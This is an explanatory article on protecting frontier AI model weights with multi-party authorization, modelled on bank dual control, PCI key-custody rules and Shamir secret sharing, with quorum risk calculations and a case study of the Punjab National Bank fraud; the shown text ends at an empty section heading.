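# Multi-party authorization for access to frontier AI model weights, designed on banking precedents

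## Dual control in banks and access to model weights

Multi-party authorization is a security arrangement in which a computer system blocks a sensitive action until a set number of people other than the requester have approved it. Banks have long used a physical version in which two employees open the vault together, so neither can empty it alone. Developers of artificial intelligence now apply the arrangement to model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Banks' good and bad experiences with two-person rules are directly relevant to a developer deciding who may access the weights and who else must agree.

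### What model weights are

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training until the model performs well. They hold everything the model has learned, and they are stored as data. In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organization RAND (2024) put the size of the leading models of the time at terabytes and cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost but needs computing power to run the stolen copy, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure of the network before training. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

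Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but stolen weights keep working on any suitable hardware, and whoever holds them can copy them at will. Once a model is public, guarding any particular copy of it is pointless. RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time leaking irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

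A developer can gather model weights onto a few secured servers, which makes them easier to defend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which sit in documents, conversations and the heads of staff and cannot be gathered in the same way. Comparing weights to the contents of a vault would make little sense if a developer could not concentrate them like this.

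### Four kinds of access

"Access to the weights" can mean several different powers, and an approval rule that suits one may be useless or unworkable for another.

The most common kind of access is use through an interface. A customer who types a question into a chatbot uses the weights, but the software returns only text and keeps the file. Researchers need richer interfaces. For fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, RAND describes a pair of functions that accept inputs and error signals and return only the model's final-layer results and the corresponding signals for the inputs. Security staff have to review such interfaces with suspicion, because even a function that returns a single weight by its position lets an engineer extract the whole file by calling it repeatedly.

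Some research requires running code near the weights without vetting it line by line. RAND offers two ways to let researchers do this, and nearly anything else with the weights except take them away. The developer can run the code on a server that caps total output, for instance at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Or it can put the machines on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may carry electronic storage in or out.

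An engineer who can change the interface's code might never open the weights file, but a small edit could turn a text-only interface into one that outputs the weights. RAND therefore classes edits to this code as sensitive interactions, alongside direct access to the weights. It recommends that at least two people approve each update, and it calls it critical that nobody can bypass the approval, whether by forcing a change through or by reaching the files outside the standard tools.

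The last kind of access is copying the full file, which developers may legitimately need to do to set up a new data center or duplicate a production model, for example. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each instance for a preset number of copies. Outside these approved copies, even authorized staff would have no direct read access. RAND concedes that much existing practice falls short of this, since popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) gives its users the full weights.

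All of these recommendations belong to SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights. The levels range from SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

### Dual control and related terms

Under dual control, which bankers also call joint custody, two or more authorized people must act together to reach or move an asset. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006) gives the standard example of a vault whose lock requires both a key and a combination. One employee has the key and another knows the combination, so neither can get to the cash alone.

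People often confuse dual control with segregation of duties, which means giving different steps of one transaction to different people so that nobody can complete it alone. In an example from BankersOnline, one employee may enter debits to an account, and a colleague who cannot make entries reconciles it. Each works alone, and the protection comes from the sequence, in which the work of one person serves as proof of the accuracy of another's, according to the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004).

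A bank can have dual control without segregation of duties, or the reverse. Two tellers who open the vault and record the cash count together are under dual control, but if they agree to steal, nobody else checks their count. If a clerk sends payments alone and a colleague checks the ledger the next morning, their duties are segregated, but the money can be gone before the check. For an asset whose loss is permanent, detecting theft only afterward is the worse weakness.

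Multi-party authorization implements dual control in software. The number of people who must act together is the quorum, written *m* of *n*, meaning any *m* people from a pool of *n*. At a bank vault, the two people do the work themselves, but in a software system the approvers are in addition to the requester. A "two-person rule" may therefore involve two people (the requester and one approver) or three (the requester and two approvers), and a policy should specify which.

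The more important difference is what enforces the rule. A vault's lock physically holds the door shut without the key. Software approvals are records that a program checks before it acts, so anyone who can alter the program or the records can bypass the approvers. Split knowledge is closer to the vault. It divides a secret, such as an encryption key, into parts held by different people, so that no one part reveals the whole. A corrupted program cannot release the key if nobody has assembled it.

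### Joint custody of trust assets

US banking regulation has an explicit two-person rule for fiduciary accounts, in which a bank looks after property for someone else, as a trustee does. Under 12 CFR 9.13, whose current wording is in the eCFR's *Custody of fiduciary assets* (1996), at least two of a national bank's fiduciary officers or employees must share "custody or control" of the assets in these accounts, and the board of directors must have chosen them for the task. The eCFR contains the same rule, in nearly the same words, for federal savings associations.

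The rule does more than require two custodians. It also has them selected in two stages. The eCFR defines fiduciary officers and employees as those to whom the board, or someone it delegates, has assigned work involving the bank's fiduciary powers, and the board designates the custodians from that group. Someone well above the daily work therefore decides who may hold the assets, and a supervisor in a hurry cannot add a colleague. The words "custody or control" cover moving an asset as well as storing it, and the requirement applies whatever the asset is worth. A companion paragraph requires the bank to keep trust assets apart from its own and to keep each account's assets separate or identifiable, because otherwise nobody could tell whether something was missing.

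The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes in *Asset Management Operations and Controls* (2011) how dual control works in practice. When a client brings in share certificates, two employees of the front office, which deals with clients and authorizes transactions, typically take possession together and make a written record of what they received. They keep joint custody until they hand the certificates to operations, the back office that stores and moves assets. Operations staff then hold the certificates jointly while the bank re-registers them, and either file them in a dual-control vault on the premises or send them to an outside depository. Written procedures must ensure that no employee can physically reach the certificates alone. If an item leaves the vault temporarily, for example for an appraisal, the bank records the movement.

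Releasing an asset is the most dangerous step, especially in a free delivery, where the asset leaves an account and no cash comes in. The OCC wants two designated front-office employees to authorize a free delivery and send detailed instructions to operations, which then carries out the transfer. Since no one in operations should be able to move assets alone, such a release can take four people. This procedure combines dual control, because two people act together at each stage, with segregation of duties, because different departments handle the stages.

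Software enforces much of the dual control in banks. Accounting systems can require two different people to complete two steps before securities move or funds go out. The OCC says management must understand this capability and set it up properly, with manual safeguards where the software cannot do it. It also notes that in many banks, staff can start a securities transaction in the bank's own accounting system or through online access to the depository's system, so a review of one employee's permissions has to cover both. A two-step release in the first system gives little protection if the same employee can log in to the second and act alone. RAND warns of the same problem when people can reach files outside the standard tools.

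The OCC also extends joint custody to blank checks, check-signing machines and the devices that guarantee signatures on securities transfers, which have little value in themselves but can be used to move assets. It advises banks to separate the power to change an asset's recorded location from the power to make free deliveries, because a false location could hide an improper delivery. Applied to model weights, this reasoning would put the decryption keys, the interface code and the inventory of copies under joint control along with the weight file.

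If a department at a small bank has too few people to divide the work, the OCC suggests that employees from elsewhere in the bank take over some functions. Where that is impractical, management has to show that it has effective compensating controls. The OCC's general guidance, *Internal Control* (2001), lists several measures that could plausibly qualify: independent reconciliation of accounts, management review of summary reports, and two consecutive weeks of absence each year for staff in sensitive positions. An AI developer with only a handful of engineers who understand its weight storage might want the same allowance. Borrowing an approver from another team would work well enough, but the compensating controls are more doubtful because most of them detect a theft only after it has happened.

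### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Banks and AI companies are most alike in the threat they face. In either, one dishonest employee, or an outsider with an employee's credentials, can do enormous damage if the system lets a single person act alone. Each kind of access to weights also has a rough counterpart in banking.

| Access to weights | Nearest bank operation | Where a second person fits |
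|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | A client reads an account statement | Approval of the interface beforehand; none per request |
| Running code near the weights | An appraiser examines an item from the vault | Entry to the environment, and whatever leaves it |
| Changing the interface's code | Staff change who can release securities | Every change, before it takes effect |
| Copying the full file | A free delivery | Every copy, before anyone makes it |

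The comparison with banks is weaker for detecting theft, because a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place. Banks look for missing assets through what the OCC calls reconcilements, in which people who neither authorize nor record transactions compare the bank's books with independent records such as a custodian's statement. The OCC expects this daily for cash and at least monthly for securities at a depository, and it expects an independent check of the bank's own vaults at least once a year. These checks can reveal a missing certificate, but a developer that counted its copies of the weights after a theft would find none missing. The only traces would be in access logs and network traffic, and if the thief altered those, or nobody looked, the developer might never find out.

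Banks can also sometimes recover stolen money, or at least make what was stolen harder to use. A bank may be able to stop payment on a check. US institutions report lost and stolen securities to a central registry, and a bank that receives a physical security in a transaction of $10,000 or more must, with some exceptions, check it against the registry. This works because a stolen certificate is worth little until someone else accepts it. A registry would not catch someone using stolen weights, because the thief can run the model privately without selling it to anyone. The closest banking equivalent is a wire transfer, because the payment is final, and the OCC calls for especially careful control of wire transfers for that reason.

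Banks scale their controls to the sum at stake, and the OCC's *Internal Control* gives the example of dual signatures above a specified limit. A similar limit is harder to set for model weights. A developer can count the bytes that leave a server and cap them, much as a bank sets a dollar limit, but RAND cautions that as little as a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and that compressed copies perform decently. A safe threshold is therefore far below the size of the file, and nobody yet knows exactly where it is.

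The hardest difference to design around is probably that weights are in constant use. A bank can keep its vault shut most of the day and require two people to open it. A commercial model has to be available online at all hours, with its weights loaded on machines that answer requests, and no pair of employees could approve each request. The two-person rule therefore has to apply to exceptions: new copies, changes to code, and admission to the environments where people work closely with the weights file. Reviewed software handles the rest unattended, so the arrangement's security depends on who can change that software.

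Value can be extracted from a model through ordinary use, which is not true of gold bars. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation needs no copy of the weights, so no approval rule for access to them could prevent it. Preventing it depends on usage limits and query monitoring, so distillation should not count for or against multi-party authorization.

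### Five questions the two-person rule leaves open

A developer that copied the wording of 12 CFR 9.13 into its security policy would still have most of the design to do. For example, the rule requires two custodians but does not specify what they may have in common. Approver independence is the degree to which an attacker can corrupt, pressure, deceive or hack one approver without doing the same to the others. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of compromising any given person, requiring two fully independent approvers reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000. But if both approvers sign whatever their shared manager sends, the attacker needs to compromise only the manager. The developer would also need to decide how much independence is enough and how to verify that it has it.

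Both the size of the approver pool and the number of required approvals involve a tradeoff between security and availability. If any two people from a pool of three can approve access, an attacker has three possible pairs to target, compared with forty-five in a pool of ten. But the smaller pool can't approve anything when two members are on leave. Requiring more approvals helps against bribery but makes delays more likely, and delays tempt people to look for ways around the process.

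Administrators can undermine any rule enforced by software. A privileged administrator account can change permissions, software or logs, and so can alter the approval system itself. The OCC therefore wants someone independent to review everything a bank's security administrators enter.

Emergencies matter more for model weights than for trust assets. Access to share certificates can usually wait until the next business day, but a model that serves customers around the clock may fail at night, when only one engineer is available. For such cases, organizations build break-glass access, an emergency route that bypasses normal approval but sets off alarms and is reviewed afterwards. Attackers will try to use this route by faking an emergency.

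Approvers may also rubber-stamp requests, approving them without checking, which still satisfies the wording of a two-person rule. According to OCC guidance, even well-trained people with the best intentions "can become distracted, careless, tired, or confused" while carrying out a control. The second employee at a vault at least sees the door open and what comes out, but someone approving a change to interface code sees some lines of text and a button, and may need an hour of expert reading to tell a routine fix from a theft.

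## Payment encryption keys: how many custodians and whom they report to

The US rule on trust assets requires at least two custodians but includes no guidance on choosing a larger number or on what the custodians may have in common. The payment card industry has detailed rules on both, written for the encryption keys that protect customers' PINs. A cash machine encrypts a customer's PIN before sending it, and the bank or processor that receives it needs a matching key. A thief with that key could read any PINs they intercepted. Keys are also a closer match for model weights than share certificates are, because a thief can steal a key by copying it.

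The custodian rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021). The Council maintains the industry's security standards, and the card brands decide who must comply and by when. In September 2026 the Council published a separate standard for managing keys of all kinds. According to *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026), a post by usd, a firm that assesses companies against PCI standards, the new standard does not replace the PIN requirements, and no organization can yet be certified under it. The new standard starts with the key-management rules now in the PIN requirements and one related standard, according to the Council's *Request for Comments*, so the custodian rules may eventually move there.

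### From sealed envelope to working key

Banks use payment keys inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and encrypts data with them without revealing them. One master key inside the module encrypts the bank's other keys, which the bank can then keep in ordinary storage, so only a few keys need human custodians. Those few are exposed when they have to be loaded into a module from outside, for instance when the bank installs a new module or restores a backup.

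To load the key into the module safely, the bank divides it into components. Each component is as long as the key, and the module typically combines them with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If one custodian of a four-bit key holds 1011 and the other holds 0110, the module computes the key as 1101. The custodian with 1011 learns nothing about the key, because the missing component could turn each bit into either value.

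The standard forbids giving each custodian half of the key, although that would be simpler. Its example is a 16-character hexadecimal key made by joining two 8-character halves. Anyone with one half has to try at most 4.3 billion values to find the other, which a computer can do quickly, while the whole key has about 18 quintillion possible values. The industry's general standard for card data also prohibits this, as shown in WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations*.

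Each component kept outside a secure device goes into an opaque, numbered, tamper-evident package. Each custodian's package then goes into a separate secure container that only the custodian and a designated backup can open. A desk drawer does not qualify. Two custodians may not keep their sealed packages in the same safe, because either one could then open both.

Key components that are sent must go by different channels, such as two courier companies. Using one courier on two different days is not enough. The standard gives no reason, but a dishonest employee at that courier could presumably intercept both packages. The standard also prohibits emailing components, even encrypted ones, unless a secure device encrypted them, partly because a company's support staff can often recover messages.

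The custodians open their packages just before loading the key and enter their components where no other person or camera can see them. If they use a portable loading device, both first check it for attachments that could record the key. The secure device combines the components internally, and the standard does not allow the combined key to exist anywhere else.

Each time a custodian removes a key component from storage, the custodian and a witness who is not a custodian of that component sign a log entry with the date, times, purpose and package number. The number on the package in the safe should match the last entry, and an assessor traces the numbers back at least to the previous audit. Banks must treat it as a possible sign of compromise if the numbers do not match or if they cannot document that a key has been under dual control since its creation. If they confirm a compromise, they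 replace the key and every key encrypted under it.

An AI developer could copy most of this arrangement for a key that encrypts stored weights. The weights may fill terabytes, but a standard encryption key can be as short as 16 bytes and would fit on a card in an envelope. The bank's remedy for a stolen key does not carry over, however. Replacing the key stops a thief from reading the bank's new messages, but re-encrypting the weights with a new key does nothing about a copy that someone has already decrypted.

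It is hard to say how much the custody rules reduce theft. usd says that payment security incidents come more often from poor key handling, including unclear responsibilities and unseparated roles, than from weak algorithms. But it gives no figures, and it sells assessments of these practices. The rules are best read as the industry's accumulated view of how custody goes wrong.

### Shamir's scheme

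The module needs every XOR component to rebuild the key. If one custodian loses a component that has no backup, nobody can rebuild the key. A developer might prefer a key that any two of three custodians can rebuild, in case one is ill or on a plane.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, in *How to Share a Secret*. The paper starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, because every such group must lack the key to at least one lock. Each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each of them a single number.

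For a quorum of two, it relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 9 and there are three custodians. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 6, and uses the line *y* = 9 + 6*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the numbers from 0 to 16 exist and larger results wrap around like the hours on a clock. The custodians' shares are the heights of the line at 1, 2 and 3:

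- Custodian 1 receives 9 + 6 = 15.
- Custodian 2 receives 9 + 12 = 21, which wraps around to 4.
- Custodian 3 receives 9 + 18 = 27, which wraps around to 10.

The secret is the height of the line at zero. Custodians 2 and 3 find that the line rises by 6 between their positions. Going back two steps from custodian 2's value of 4 gives 4 − 12 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17. Custodians 1 and 2 find a rise of 4 − 15 = −11, which is also 6 modulo 17, and going back one step from custodian 1's value of 15 gives 15 − 6 = 9.

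Custodian 1, acting alone, knows only that the line has height 15 at position 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 15. If the secret were 1, the slope would be 14, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely and a thief who steals one share learns nothing about the secret.

A quorum of three uses a parabola, *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *s* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random. It takes three points to determine a parabola, so two shares reveal nothing about *s*. Larger quorums add more terms. The arithmetic is the same for a real 128-bit key, except that a prime larger than any possible key replaces 17.

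The PIN standard accepts *m*-of-*n* schemes that use a recognized method such as Shamir's, but *m* is the number of shares required, which can exceed the number of people. If three of five shares rebuild the key, for example, the standard allows one custodian to hold two of them, so two people can rebuild it. A developer that wants to require three people should say so explicitly and give each custodian one share.

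Reassigning shares can also give one person enough of them to reconstruct the key. If any two of three shares suffice, a custodian who once held share A must never receive share B or C, even after handing A to someone else, because the custodian may have kept a copy of A or memorized it. A developer using such a scheme would need a permanent record of who has seen each share.

### Divided keys compared with software approvals

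Valentin Averin of the payment-security company Foregenix says people often mistake dual control for split knowledge. A bank can have dual control without split knowledge if, say, two employees must each enter a password before a module exports a key, but the complete key sits inside the module throughout. The PIN standard requires both dual control and split knowledge when staff load a key from components.

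A system that only requires two approvals resembles the module with two passwords. It keeps the protected material in one piece, so an attacker who controls the program can bypass the approvers. If the key exists only as shares in separate safes, the attacker must reach enough of the safes or the people who can open them.

Software approval has two advantages of its own. First, an approver can authorize a particular action, such as copying one file to one named server, and the system can refuse everything else. When custodians combine their shares, they rebuild a key that its holder can use as often as they like to decrypt whatever it was made for. Second, a developer can withdraw an approver's permission in seconds. With key shares, the developer must assume that a former custodian remembers their share, and must replace the key if enough former custodians could together rebuild it.

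Split knowledge also protects a key only while the key is in pieces. Once the custodians have loaded it, the hardware security module (HSM) holds the whole key and uses it thousands of times a day without human supervision. Banks can accept this because the HSM performs the encryption itself, so the key does not have to leave it. Model weights can't be protected this way, because the chips that run a model need the weights in usable form and an HSM is far too small and slow to run the model.

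Split knowledge therefore suits backup copies, archived models and weights in transit between data centers. Weights on machines that serve customers still depend on software approvals. A developer could reasonably use both, splitting the master key for stored weights among custodians and requiring approval for each request to copy or open them.

### Whom the custodians report to

Requirement 25-1.4 of the PIN standard applies to "key custodians sufficient to form the necessary threshold to create a key", who "must not directly report to the same individual". The rule is meant to ensure that custodians are "free from undue influence in discharging their custodial duties".

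Under a companion rule, a custodian and that custodian's direct reports must not together hold enough components for a quorum. Otherwise, a manager with one component could demand the other from a subordinate.

The reporting-line rule is easier to satisfy when the quorum is higher, which may help a developer with few suitable teams. If the key needs all three of its components, only one custodian needs a different manager from the other two. If any two of five shares suffice, every pair is a quorum, so no two custodians may have the same manager and the organization needs five managers. If the scheme requires three of five shares, up to two custodians may share each manager, so three managers are enough.

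The rule is useful because assessors can check it by comparing the list of custodians with the organization chart. They also check that nobody has held enough different components over time to rebuild the key. An AI developer could automatically compare its list of custodians with its personnel records whenever an employee changes teams. Friendships, debts and loyalties also matter, but an organization chart doesn't show them.

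Because the rule covers only direct reporting, two custodians with different managers comply even if both managers answer to the same director, who may be able to pressure all four people. The rule cannot extend all the way up, since everyone in a company eventually answers to the chief executive. A developer could apply it one or two levels further up than banks must, or choose one custodian from a department with a different purpose, such as legal or internal audit.

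The PCI Security Standards Council makes an exception if the "overall organization is of insufficient size" and its "reporting structure cannot support this requirement". In that case, "procedural controls can be implemented". The organization must then do all of the following:

- It must ensure that custodians do not report to each other, so a manager cannot be a custodian alongside a subordinate.
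- It must train custodians not to share their components with their direct manager.
- It must have custodians sign agreements that include an attestation to the requirement.
- It must train custodians in how to report violations.

Version 2.0 of the standard, from 2014, introduced these criteria, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Modifications v2*. They are weaker than the main rule. Training and a signature may help a custodian refuse an improper request, but the manager who makes the request still controls the custodian's pay and promotion.

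Most leading AI developers could not use the exception, because it depends on the size of the whole organization. A company with thousands of employees would not qualify even if only six engineers understood its weight storage, so it would have to find custodians outside the six. This is more practical than it sounds, because a custodian of a key share does not need to understand the storage system, only to keep the share safe and recognize when a request for it is irregular.

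Banks can also draw custodians from different employers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 3* (2021) address a cloud provider that keeps its HSMs in another company's data center. The data center's staff are not allowed login rights to the modules. Either the provider's staff open the cabinets under dual control, or pre-authorized data center staff open them in pairs, for an approved purpose and within a set time, while the provider watches. The camera images go to a server that the provider controls at a different site. AI developers that rent computing space are in nearly the same situation. Splitting physical and logical access between two companies prevents either company's management from ordering both kinds of access.

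### Quorum and pool size

The number of people who could take part matters as much as the number who must. Suppose that each eligible person has a 1% chance of being corruptible during a year, whether through bribery, threats or a hacked account, and that these chances are independent. If any two people can release the weights, the developer is exposed whenever the pool contains at least two corruptible people. For a pool of *n*, the probability is

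1 − 0.99^*n* − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n*−1).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that nobody in the pool is corruptible and that exactly one person is. For a pool of five, they are 95.099% and 4.803%, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that at least two people are corruptible. With the same rule that two people must agree, that chance rises to 1.7% for a pool of 20 and 26% for a pool of 100.

Risk grows this quickly because five people form only 10 pairs, while 100 people form 4,950. Software makes it easy to create a large pool by accident, for example when a developer lets every senior engineer approve every other's requests. The PIN standard limits organizations to the fewest custodians they need, such as a primary and a backup for each component. RAND proposes numerical limits on access to weights.

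Requiring a third person helps a lot when the pool is large. With 20 eligible people, the chance that at least three are corruptible is 0.1%, compared with 1.7% for at least two. With 100 people, the chance of at least three is still about 8%, so a developer with a pool that size would do better to shrink it.

These probabilities are illustrative and not based on data about real custodians. They also measure the opportunity for theft rather than theft itself. Two corruptible employees still have to find each other, and an insider who propositions the wrong colleague may be reported. An intelligence service that can approach everyone in the pool separately has less of this problem, so the calculation describes that attacker better than it describes a lone dishonest engineer.

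The banks' arrangement of primary and backup custodians differs slightly from a rule that any two of *n* custodians can rebuild the key. Suppose a key has two components, each with a primary and a backup custodian. Two holders of the same component cannot rebuild the key, so only four of the six possible pairs can. If each person has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that a compromised pair can rebuild the key is 0.04%, compared with 0.06% if any two of the four could. The developer can also assign each component to a different department, so that rebuilding the key always requires someone from both.

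### What a larger quorum costs in availability

Suppose the pool has five people and each is reachable with probability 70% when a request arrives, again independently. A quorum of two fails if nobody or only one person is reachable, which has a probability of 0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 3%. A quorum of three also fails when exactly two people are reachable, which raises the failure rate to about 16%.

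If a developer moved from two approvals to three without enlarging the pool of approvers, roughly one request in six would therefore stall, rather than one in thirty. A few hours' wait may not matter for a planned copy to a new data center, but it would matter for an urgent repair to a live service.

The primary-and-backup layout does poorly on this measure. Each component has at least one reachable holder 91% of the time, so both do 83% of the time, and the arrangement fails the other 17%. Letting any two of the same four people act would reduce failures to 8%. Banks can use the stricter layout because they can schedule key loading days ahead. A developer could likewise schedule access to archived models.

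Enlarging the pool along with the quorum works better than raising the quorum alone. If any three of seven people can approve, a request fails 2.9% of the time, about as often as with two of five, but the chance of a corruptible quorum falls from 0.1% to about 0.003%. These failure rates are optimistic because they assume that people become unreachable independently. Unless they live in different time zones, people become unreachable together during a holiday or at three in the morning.

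### One cause that corrupts everyone

These figures all assume that approvers fail independently, and real approvers rarely do. They may share a manager, which the reporting-line rule addresses, or use devices that run the same software. The fraud at Punjab National Bank succeeded with approvers who were not independent.

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a shared cause corrupts the whole pool of custodians, with the individual 1% chances unchanged. If two of five custodians are required, the total risk is 0.5% plus 99.5% of the earlier 0.1%, or 0.60%, and the shared cause accounts for five-sixths of it.

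| Approvals needed | Corruptible quorum, independent causes only | Corruptible quorum, with the shared cause added | Too few people reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.10% | 0.60% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 16% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.003% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| 2 of 20 | 1.7% | 2.2% | under 0.01% |
| 3 of 20 | 0.10% | 0.60% | under 0.01% |

Requiring a third approver from the pool of five lowers the total risk only from 0.60% to 0.50%, because the hundredfold reduction applies only to independent causes and not to the shared one. It also produces five times as many stalled requests. Requiring all five people would leave the risk at 0.50%. If the developer instead kept two approvals and halved the risk from the shared cause to 0.25%, the total would fall to 0.35% with no loss of availability.

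The result depends on the inputs. When two of five people must approve, the independent risk exceeds a 0.5% shared cause once each person's chance of being corruptible passes about 2.3%. At 5% per person, a third approver is well worth adding because it cuts the total risk from 2.7% to 0.6%. A large pool also changes the result, as the rows for 20 people show. A developer with a small, well-vetted pool should work on independence first. One that doubts its vetting, or cannot shrink its pool, has more reason to require a third approval.

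In the table, requiring three of 20 custodians also carries the same risk as requiring two of five, and requests almost never stall, but the larger pool is harder to staff. Under the reporting-line rule, no three of the 20 may share a manager, so the developer needs at least ten managers with suitable staff. It also has to vet and train four times as many people. A pool of around seven is easier to run and performs almost as well.

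Separate reporting lines address the risk of a shared manager, but not the risk of shared devices. If one central system updates every approver's company laptop, whoever controls that system may be able to approve requests in everyone's name. The PIN standard accepts separate loading devices for each key component as one form of dual control, and with these, a tampered device exposes only one component. But the components are still combined in a single module, and adding custodians doesn't protect the key from faulty or malicious software there.

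## Punjab National Bank: approvers who were not independent

On February 14, 2018, the state-controlled Punjab National Bank (PNB) told the Bombay Stock Exchange that it had found fraudulent transactions worth 11,380 crore rupees (about $1.8 billion) at one branch in Mumbai. The bank later raised the figure to about 13,645 crore, according to Scroll.in's *CBI files first chargesheet in Punjab National Bank scam*. The transactions were guarantees that one employee should have sent and another approved. Investigators say a deputy manager had the passwords for both jobs.

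The guarantees went to jewelry companies linked to Nirav Modi and his uncle, Mehul Choksi. India's federal police, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), treat these as two cases. In the Modi case, the bank's losses come from 150 guarantees worth 6,498 crore rupees, about $1 billion, which the branch issued between February and May 2017. The Choksi case involves another 7,081 crore, according to The Hindu's *CBI files second chargesheet in PNB-Nirav Modi fraud case* (2018). Bank investigators found about 1,200 unrecorded guarantees for Modi's companies dating back to 2011, and bank officials say the companies used new guarantees to repay old ones.

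### How a letter of undertaking works

The guarantees were letters of undertaking, which help an Indian importer borrow from a bank abroad at lower interest rates than in India. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2021), a British extradition judgment from Westminster Magistrates' Court, summarizes a PNB manager's statement explaining the procedure. The importer applies with invoices and shipping papers. The branch head approves the letter if the importer has a large enough credit limit or deposits cash worth 110% of the amount. The foreign exchange staff then send the guarantee to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. They also record it in PNB's core ledger and charge a commission.

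The foreign bank lends based on the SWIFT message, without seeing PNB's ledger. If the importer does not repay on time, PNB must repay the loan. Anyone who can send the message can therefore commit PNB's money, even without the branch head's approval.

A CBI charge sheet quoted in The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* (2018) divides the sending step among a maker, a verifier and an authorizer. In banking, the maker usually enters a message, the verifier checks it and the authorizer releases it.

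### What investigators allege

According to CBI court papers, the deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, used passwords that let him both send and approve SWIFT messages. In at least some instances a more junior official could do the same, according to Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters report. According to the charge sheet in the Choksi case, the branch issued ten letters in one day, worth about $28.5 million in total. The junior official, Manoj Kharat, was both maker and verifier for these letters, and Shetty was the authorizer, so two people filled three roles.

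The Tribune reported that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level SWIFT password illegally and shared it with employees and directors of Modi's company. If that is true, the customer could have approved its own guarantees, but a reported statement by a suspect in custody is weak evidence.

Employees at the bank apparently shared passwords in ordinary work as well as in the fraud. A senior PNB executive told Reuters that it happened when branches were busy: "You do somebody else's work, somebody else does your work." A dishonest employee who borrows a login attracts no attention where honest employees routinely do the same.

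PNB's own investigators described wider failures in a 162-page report, which Reuters obtained and Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) covers. Shetty, a mid-level employee, should have needed a senior colleague's approval for anything above 2.5 million rupees (roughly $40,000), but he had unlimited approval powers. The investigators did not explain how he got them. Bank policy allowed an officer at most three years in one office, but Shetty spent seven at the branch. The bank issued three orders to transfer him and carried out none. The investigators faulted 54 officials, from clerks to heads of regional offices, but did not say whether those who failed to monitor the branch knew of the fraud.

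### What the courts have decided

The most detailed judicial findings come from Britain, where Modi was arrested in 2019. The extradition judge found that Shetty had issued the letters without recording them or taking adequate cash deposits. The judge thought the only reasonable explanation for the missing entries was an intent to mislead the bank and prevent detection. But an extradition court decides only whether there is enough evidence for a conviction to be possible, and the judge left guilt to be decided at a trial in India.

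Modi's lawyers argued that the letters were an ordinary credit facility that PNB had provided openly for years, and that everyone who needed to know about it did. The judge thought it implausible that the bank had knowingly lent so much without security, and noted that the companies had never produced a document approving the facility. Shetty's lawyer has said his client is not guilty. According to ThePrint, the charge sheet in the Choksi case alleges that Choksi's companies paid Shetty 10 million rupees. The International Chamber of Commerce reported in 2019 that Shetty denied gaining financially.

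The main cases are still open. Deccan Chronicle's *Nirav Modi Aide Denied Bail In PNB Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a Mumbai court refused bail to one of the accused in October 2026, and the related money-laundering case was still before a special court in November. Reports differ on Modi's extradition. Singh's *Endgame for Nirav Modi, extradition likely* (2026) reported on July 7 that Modi had lost his last appeal, at the European Court of Human Rights. Three weeks later, India's foreign ministry said legal proceedings were continuing, according to ANI's *Nirav Modi Extradition Awaits UK Court Ruling* (2026). Choksi was still in a Belgian jail in September 2026, although Belgium's top court had rejected his final appeal in December 2025, according to Raj's *India renews Choksi extradition push* (2026).

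How far up the bank any collusion went is also unsettled. The CBI alleged in 2018 that PNB's former chief executive and other senior managers knew of the fraud and misled the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank (The Week, 2018). But in September 2026 a company tribunal found no material showing that one of them, former executive director Sanjiv Sharan, was complicit, though it did not consider this conclusive (Lotlikar, *NCLT Removes Former PNB Executive Director Sanjiv Sharan*).

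### Why nobody saw the missing entries

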